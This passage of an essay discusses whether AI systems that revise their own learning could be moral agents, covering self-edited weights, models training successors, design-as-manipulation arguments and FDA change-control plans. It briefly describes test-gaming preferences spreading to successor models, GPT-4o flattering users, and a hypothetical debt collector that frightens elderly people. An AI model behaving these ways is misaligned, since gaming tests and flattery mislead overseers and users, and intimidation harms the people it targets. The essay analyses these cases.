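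Dupoux and colleagues can reply that a fixed controller doesn't prevent flexible learning. People pick up study methods at school, and a fixed controller that paid attention to teachers would make this possible. This is a good reply, but practice seems to improve the human controller too. *Metacognitive Skill Learning* (Conway-Smith, 2026) cites evidence that training makes people better at monitoring and directing their own thinking, and proposes that deliberate strategies gradually become automatic.

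### What was in use by late 2026

By late November 2026 there was no good public evidence that any widely used AI assistant revised its own weights. Some other software, such as systems that predict which advertisement someone will click, has long updated its weights from use. Engineers decide what those systems learn from and what counts as a good prediction, so the systems resemble the triage tool that updated itself every month.

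Several projects came closer to a system that revises its own learning. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* describes a method Google researchers presented in October. The model holds new information in temporary memory while people use it. During a scheduled "sleep", it moves this information into lasting weights and practises on examples it generates. In one test, it learned to translate a series of new languages with almost no loss of the earlier ones. The method follows training rules that people set, and Google hadn't announced any product that used it.

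The startup Trajectory already had customers using its platform, which automatically retrains open models on feedback from a company's daily work. According to Inc. Russia, these customers include the legal AI firm Harvey. The founders say that people stay in control of the training and that this makes their approach safer than unsupervised self-improvement.

The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes the most direct attempt at self-revision, an experiment by Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and colleagues. They gave a model of 27 billion weights access to those weights, its graded answers to practice maths problems and a workspace without training tools. The model could test each edit before submitting or withdrawing it. In eight sessions it submitted three edits and withdrew five. The best edit raised its accuracy on new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%, and another made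 no significant difference. Each session began from the original weights, so the gains didn't accumulate. Three smaller versions either made no edit or damaged themselves. Nobody had independently repeated the experiment, and the researchers want a person to approve every AI-edited model.

### Models that help to train their successors

A model can also revise another model. In an experiment that Rikiya Takehi and colleagues published in November, GPT-6 Astra changed 0.016% of a small model's weights, which raised the small model's score on a maths test from 7.9% to 48.1%. The models Astra edited were thousands of times smaller than Astra, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains*. The article also quotes Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford, who thinks Astra could probably do this only because its training included earlier experiments by people.

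AI companies already use their models to build the next ones. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised the work that Claude led. These figures come from ratings by Anthropic's own models, so an outside check would be valuable.

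Suppose Claude writes the program that will score its successor's answers during training. Claude's own weights stay the same, and it keeps any fault that the program is meant to correct. It is more like a teacher who writes a better textbook after noticing what her own teachers got wrong. She has thought hard about how people learn, but only her pupils learn differently as a result. Zweiger and colleagues point out that SEAL could also be split this way, with one model writing the self-edits and another learning from them. The first model would do much the same writing but would no longer be revising its own learning.

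The case is less clear if Anthropic trains the new model starting from the old one's weights. The successor then inherits most of what its predecessor learned, and we could reasonably describe the two as one system that has changed. We could even count every version of Claude as a single system. But Anthropic's staff and procedures connect the versions, so the system that revises its learning would be the company together with its models. OpenAI learned in a similar way when it changed its tests after withdrawing the flattering version of GPT-4o.

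We can't tell from the 26% figure how much of this revision is Claude's, because it doesn't show who decided what to reward the next model for. That decision matters most for responsibility, and it is also where a fault can spread. If a model tends to prefer code that passes tests to code that is correct, it may write training tests with the same weakness, and its successor may learn the same preference without anyone having chosen it.

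### Whether revising one's standards is enough

Suppose a debt-collection system could do everything Liu and van der Schaar ask for. It finds that letters sent on Fridays bring in more money, so it changes when it sends them. It then notices that its measure of success ignores people who pay once and never again, so it improves the measure. Later it finds that old people pay fastest when frightened, so it starts to frighten them.

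This system has revised a belief, a method and a standard. But it treats people's fear only as a predictor of payment, and its ability to learn doesn't require it to treat fear as a reason to stop. Higher-order learning is therefore not enough for moral agency. If the system had revised its standard because it was frightening people, that would be some evidence of moral agency, but only because of the reason for the change.

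Some philosophers, following Kant, hold that reasoning alone can show anyone what is right. If so, the debt collector might eventually discover morality, but a fixed system that reasoned equally well could reach the same conclusion within one conversation.

Higher-order learning might still help make a system's values its own, as Fischer and Ravizza require. Some philosophers think no amount of learning could do this, because designers gave the system the standards it learns by.

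### Design as manipulation

The philosophers Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä argued in 2019 that a robot's history would prevent it from being responsible even if it had every other capacity that moral agency requires. They rely on a thought experiment by Alfred Mele about two philosophers, Ann and Beth. Ann has worked hard for years because she values philosophy above almost everything else. Beth values other things more, until brainwashers secretly give her Ann's values overnight, with no chance to assess them first. Mele concludes that Ann acts autonomously on these values and Beth doesn't. Hakli and Mäkelä think the robot is in the same position as Beth.

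Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, develops a similar argument. He distinguishes limiting what someone can do from controlling what she wants. If a man secretly prevents a woman from doing anything except harm her neighbour, she may still be responsible for the harm, because she may have wanted to do it anyway. If he implants the desire to harm her neighbour, she isn't responsible. The argument then goes as follows:

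1. People aren't responsible for a choice when someone else secretly implanted the beliefs and desires that led to it.
2. The designers of a machine give it goals and ways of evaluating its options so that it will serve their purpose.
3. The machine is therefore in the same position as a manipulated person, and is permanently excused.

Courtenage doesn't excuse companies, although people design them too. A company's members have wills that its founders didn't design, and they can change its aims.

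He also considers a machine that changes its own design. He thinks this wouldn't help, because the machine would judge its design by standards that came from that design, and the manipulation would carry over into every revision. If he is right, SEAL's successors would be no closer to responsibility even if they could revise everything about their learning.

This argument proves too much, because humans don't choose their starting points either. Claire grew up believing that white people are superior. When she rejects that belief, she relies on a respect for evidence that she also learned from other people. If standards that come from others make every later revision worthless, then neither Claire nor anyone else is responsible for what they believe.

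Courtenage accepts that people can be free enough to be responsible even though others have shaped them. He cites the philosopher Michael Garnett, who proposes a threshold below which other people's influence leaves enough freedom. Courtenage allows that a machine might also be free enough if its design influences it weakly enough. His example is a robot with the general goal of making people happy that has to learn for itself how to do so. He doesn't say where the threshold is, so his conclusion about machines depends on how much control their designers have.

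Designers have less control over trained models than his argument assumes. OpenAI's published rules discouraged flattery, but GPT-4o flattered people anyway. Nobody implanted that tendency on purpose. This weakens the comparison with a manipulator, but it doesn't make the tendency GPT-4o's own, just as Beth's new values wouldn't have been her own if a head injury had given them to her.

A better reason to doubt the comparison is that the brainwashers overrode values Beth already had, whereas a new model, like a newborn child, has no earlier values to override. In this respect, training is more like an upbringing than like brainwashing. We don't usually excuse adults merely because their parents deliberately taught them to be honest or ambitious. One reason is that they have since had the chance to question what they were taught. A system that could examine the values it got from training,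 and discard those it rejected, would have a similar chance. Higher-order learning could therefore answer much of the argument from design, provided the system also understood moral reasons.

SEAL is far from this because it can't examine the reward that shapes it. A system that could discard its developer's values would be dangerous if it judged badly. Dupoux and colleagues warn that giving a system more freedom to explore makes it harder to keep it to its intended aims, and suggest that people may need to audit and restrict the controller. Matthias's argument that makers can't control machines that learn would apply more strongly to such a system, because nobody could predict even its standards. The developer would still be accountable for releasing it.

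### Approving changes in advance

*In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of updating a model in use is that the model loses its certification. Test results and safety reviews apply to one exact set of weights, and after an update nobody knows whether they still hold.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has a partial solution. The maker of a device normally needs new permission for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to approve certain future changes together with the device, in what it calls a predetermined change control plan. For software that uses AI, its guidance asks for three things:

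- A description of the planned changes.
- A protocol for making them, which covers the data, the retraining, the tests that each new version must pass and how the maker will release it.
- An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the protocol deals with those risks.

The maker can then make these changes without a new application, as long as the device keeps its intended use. A significant change outside the plan generally needs a new application. The plan can cover updates that the software makes automatically, including updates that differ from one hospital to another.

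For the triage tool in the emergency department, a plan might allow monthly retraining if each new version still recognised at least 80% of urgent patients aged 75 or over. A test with only 100 such patients could not enforce this rule reliably, because a version whose true rate was 80% would often score anywhere between 72% and 88% by chance. The plan might instead allow each version to do one percentage point worse than the last, but the tool could then get 12 points worse in a year without breaking the rule. It would be safer to use a larger test and compare every version with the original.

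A plan of this kind lets the tool change what it has learned but fixes in advance the standard it must meet. A tool that learned as SEAL does might qualify, since every new version would have to pass the same tests whatever it had trained on. A tool that revised its own definition of an urgent patient probably wouldn't, because nobody could say beforehand which tests it should pass.

Even with the FDA's approval, most of the work falls to the developer, which has to run the tests honestly, hold back any version that fails, keep records and tell hospitals what has changed. The supervising clinician needs to know when a new version arrives. The hospital should count missed patients across all its clinicians and be able to go back to an earlier version while the developer investigates.
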